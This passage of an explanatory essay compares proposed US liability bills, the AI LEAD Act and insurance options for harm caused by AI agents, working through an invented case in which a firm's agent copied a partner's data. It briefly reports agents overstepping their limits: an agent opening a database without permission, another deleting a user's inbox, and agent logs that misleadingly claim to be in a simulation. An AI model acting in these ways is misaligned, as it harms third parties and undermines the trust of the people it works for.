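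Under both bills, if a person acting in the same way would have had a certain state of mind, such as intent, the court presumes that the AI system had it too, and the developer can't object that AI has no mind. The developer's liability resembles an employer's liability for an employee. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* calls an earlier Rhode Island version "similar to strict liability". "Similar" is accurate because the developer is liable only for conduct that would be wrongful in a human.

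The New York State Assembly's *Understanding Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) went to a committee in June 2025. It would apply only to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and $100 million to train, and would protect only people who weren't using the model. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 5224* (2025) had a similar limit. Its successor, *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026), went to a committee in February 2026. It drops the limit to non-users and would apply to anyone who trains an AI system or fine-tunes one (trains it further on new data). Weil was still describing the gap as current law in October. California's AB 316 does much less than these bills would, since it only bars the excuse that an AI system acted autonomously.

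| Proposal | Who pays | For what harm | What the defendant can argue |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIM Act draft | Developer | Harm that its agents do to third parties | Reasonable care is no defence |
| AI LEAD Act | Developer, sometimes the deployer | Injury, property damage, financial or reputational loss, serious distress | The system had no defect, or a deployer substantially modified it |
| New York bill | Developer of a very large model | Harm to non-users that negligence law recognises | The user could have anticipated the act, or the model met a human standard of care |
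| Rhode Island bill of 2026 | Anyone who trains or fine-tunes a system | All injuries except defamation | The user intended the act or carelessly caused it, or the model met a human standard of care |

Both states also exempt "capabilities failures", in which a model performs worse than its user expected but does nothing that would be wrongful if a human did it. An agent that books the wrong flight would usually fall under this exemption.

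In New York, the defence about a human standard of care defeats only the new strict liability, but in Rhode Island it is an "absolute defense" that also defeats claims under existing law. There, a developer that carelessly released a model could escape an ordinary negligence claim because the model behaved as a careful person would. The Rhode Island text also applies its defences to a "covered model", a term left over from the previous year that it no longer defines.

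Christopher Gilrein of TechNet, an association of technology companies, wrote to the Rhode Island committee that the presumption about mental states is an "unworkable legal fiction" because AI systems have no intent (Gilrein, 2026). But the law already treats companies as persons even though they have no minds, and a jury would only have to decide what a human in the agent's place would have known. The harder problem is how a developer could rebut the presumption. The developer might produce a log in which the agent wrote that everything was a simulation, but Anthropic's reruns of Mythos 5 showed that such statements can be weak evidence.

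### Should the developer pay?

Supporters of developer liability usually argue that developers are best placed to prevent the harm, that they can spread its cost over many customers, and that nobody will pay if they don't.

The claim about prevention is partly right. Lior told Axios that frontier labs are often best positioned to bear primary responsibility, though companies that host and deploy models may deserve a share. The Rhode Island Business Coalition disagrees. Chenevert (2026) wrote on its behalf that the original developer has "little to no visibility or control" over how others use a model, and that whoever controls a step should be responsible for it.

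Chenevert's principle is sensible, but it doesn't support his conclusion. Training is also a step, and only the developer controls it. A large provider can also see what a model does when it runs the model on its own servers, as Anthropic showed by searching 481 million transcripts. But Chenevert is right about passwords in shared files and tasks without limits, which a provider can't fix remotely. If the developer had to pay for everything, users would have less reason to be careful, unless the rule also reduced the payment for harm the user could easily have prevented.

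Justice Roger Traynor made the argument about spreading costs in *Escola v. Coca-Cola* (1944), a case about an exploding bottle. He wrote that one injury can overwhelm its victim, while a manufacturer can insure against it and add the cost to its prices. Using the figures from the earlier calculation about the sales firm, if each of 10,000 customers creates an expected loss of 1,410 dollars a year, a provider that had to pay for those losses would add 117.50 dollars a month to each subscription. That is a large increase on a price of 20 dollars, but the provider could avoid it for a year with the million-dollar fix from the same calculation.

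These figures also count against Gilrein's claim that strict liability "removes the incentive for investment in safety measures". A developer that must pay for every harm saves money whenever preventing one costs less than paying for it. It cannot, however, avoid payment by showing that it behaved reasonably. Strict liability also affects how much of an activity a company takes on. If some harm remains after every sensible precaution, the developer may decide that a risky kind of agent isn't worth selling. A negligence claim rarely influences that decision.

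Spreading the cost works badly for small developers. Under the Rhode Island bill, a student who fine-tunes a model and gives it away has the same liability as OpenAI but no customers to share the cost. New York's threshold would protect the student, but it would also exempt a company that trains a model as capable as the covered ones more efficiently. A revenue threshold would better identify who can spread the cost.

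Open-weight models raise the same problem on a larger scale. Gilrein warned that strict liability would discourage developers from releasing them, since anyone can adapt a released model without the developer's knowledge. The EU directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The Future of Life Institute's separate model bill on product liability would hold the frontier developer liable as the manufacturer unless somebody "substantially and unforeseeably" altered the model, according to the institute's summary. The rule seems fair, but people remove safeguards from open models so routinely that hardly any developer could call that unforeseeable.

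There may be nobody to sue when an agent runs on a private computer. In an interview with the Harvard Gazette (2026), a collaborator of the law professor Jonathan Zittrain compared agents to dogs and wolves. Someone bitten by a Pomeranian can sue its owner, but a wolf has no owner to sue. Making the developer liable is like suing the breeder of the wolf's grandparents. That may be the only option left, but it requires tracing the agent to its developer.

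The claim that nobody else will pay is true only when Weil's four conditions hold, and in that case the victim bears the cost. Defenders of the present rules have to explain why the partner, which gained nothing from the agent, should subsidise the companies that did. Their best explanation is that useful inventions benefit many people who never pay the inventor. A developer that had to cover all the harm but earned only a fraction of the benefit might abandon a model that benefits society overall.

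This worry is reasonable for medical research or free models, but weaker for an agent that books sales meetings, because the people who benefit are mostly the ones who pay for it. If a firm wouldn't pay $137.50 a month for an agent that costs outsiders $117.50, the agent probably isn't worth having.

### Insurance and defendants without money

Winning damages in court doesn't compensate a victim if the defendant can't pay. Businesses usually cover this risk with liability insurance, but a policy pays only what the policyholder legally owes. If no one is liable for an agent's act, liability insurers owe nothing.

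General liability insurance, the basic cover that most American businesses carry, may no longer cover harm caused by an AI agent. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, released exclusions for generative AI. Insurers can choose whether to add them, so two similar firms may have quite different cover. General liability policies mainly pay for injuries and damage to physical property, and a business worried about data usually needs separate cyber insurance.

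Insurers have reasons to be cautious. *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, by the actuary James Li, describes an agent running on OpenClaw that deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, a director at Meta Superintelligence Labs. Another agent escalated a dispute with an insurance company, which reopened an investigation. Li concludes that such acts are hard to price because records are limited and the same agent behaves differently from one run to the next. Gilrein also argues that open-ended liability would be hard to insure. But insurers learned to price cover for cars and factories from claims, and they will see few claims involving agents while hardly anyone is liable for what agents do.

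Legislators could make insurance compulsory, as most American states do for drivers. Victims would then have somebody solvent to claim from, and insurers could charge more for models that often break rules. This would be hard to enforce, because a person running a private copy of a model could just not buy a policy. Britain has the same problem with cars, and its Motor Insurers' Bureau, which all motor insurers pay for, compensates people hit by uninsured or untraced drivers. A similar fund could pay the victims of agents that nobody can trace.

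Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot and the Net* (2025) compares liability, legal protection for companies that follow good practice, and compensation that doesn't depend on fault. A no-fault fund would pay victims much faster than a lawsuit would, but it would do little to make agents safer unless companies whose agents caused more harm had to contribute more.

The AI LEAD Act makes the deployer liable in place of a developer that can't pay or is beyond the court's reach. The deployer could then claim the money back from the developer, but that claim is worth little if the developer is bankrupt. The rule protects victims at the expense of small businesses that deploy agents, which would have good reason to check who made their agent and whether that company could survive a lawsuit.

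Even the largest developer couldn't pay for the worst disasters. Suppose a company worth 100 billion dollars creates a risk of a trillion-dollar catastrophe. It can lose no more than it has, so liability deters it only as much as if the harm were a tenth as large. Weil has proposed that courts award extra damages when a smaller incident shows that a much worse one was possible. The company would then pay for the larger risk while it still had money. Courts normally reserve such damages for malicious or reckless conduct, so judges or legislators would have to change that rule.

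### Who would pay the partner?

In the invented case, the partner is a company, so it can't recover its 40,000 dollars under the EU directive. Claims under American product liability law and the rule on abnormally dangerous activities also fail, because the agent only copied data and injured nobody.

Among the proposals with a full text, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* would help the partner most. The partner could claim its financial loss from the provider if the partner showed that the model was defective or the provider careless. As long as the provider could pay, the firm would drop out of the case, since the firm had neither modified the agent nor deliberately misused it. The Act would apply to lawsuits begun after its enactment, even if the harm came earlier.

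The provider might then try to recover the 40,000 dollars from the firm under the indemnity in its terms. The Act bans terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability, but it is unclear whether an indemnity counts as such a limit. The Future of Life Institute's product bill is clearer because it would void contracts in which a frontier developer shifts its liability onto another business.

Under the Rhode Island bill, the partner would probably recover nothing because the firm was careless, a strange result given that it could have recovered if the firm had been careful. A human who knowingly opened the database without permission would have committed a crime, so the agent's conduct meets the bill's test. But the provider would point to the missing sentence in the firm's instructions. If the firm's carelessness caused the break-in, the provider isn't strictly liable, and the partner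 would have to sue the firm for negligence. That claim would probably fail because the partner's loss is purely financial.

New York's version might be even worse for the partner. The provider would not be liable if the user could reasonably have anticipated the conduct, so its liability would shrink as published incidents made its model's faults better known. Legislators could fix both bills by letting the victim claim from the developer first and the developer then recover a fair share from a careless user.

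The directory would gain little from the state bills. If the profiles were public and nobody had accepted the site's terms, a human who copied them would probably have committed neither a civil wrong nor a crime. Under the AI LEAD Act, the 7,000 dollars would count as financial harm, but the directory would have to show that copying public pages after a rate limit resulted from a defect. The 4,000 recipients would get nothing under either approach, because one unwanted sales email does not amount to an injury.

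None of these bills is in force, so the partner can't rely on them. The partner's best chance of recovering the 40,000 dollars is probably its own cyber insurance, if it has any. The insurer could then try to recover the money from the firm or the provider, but it could bring only the claims that the partner had.
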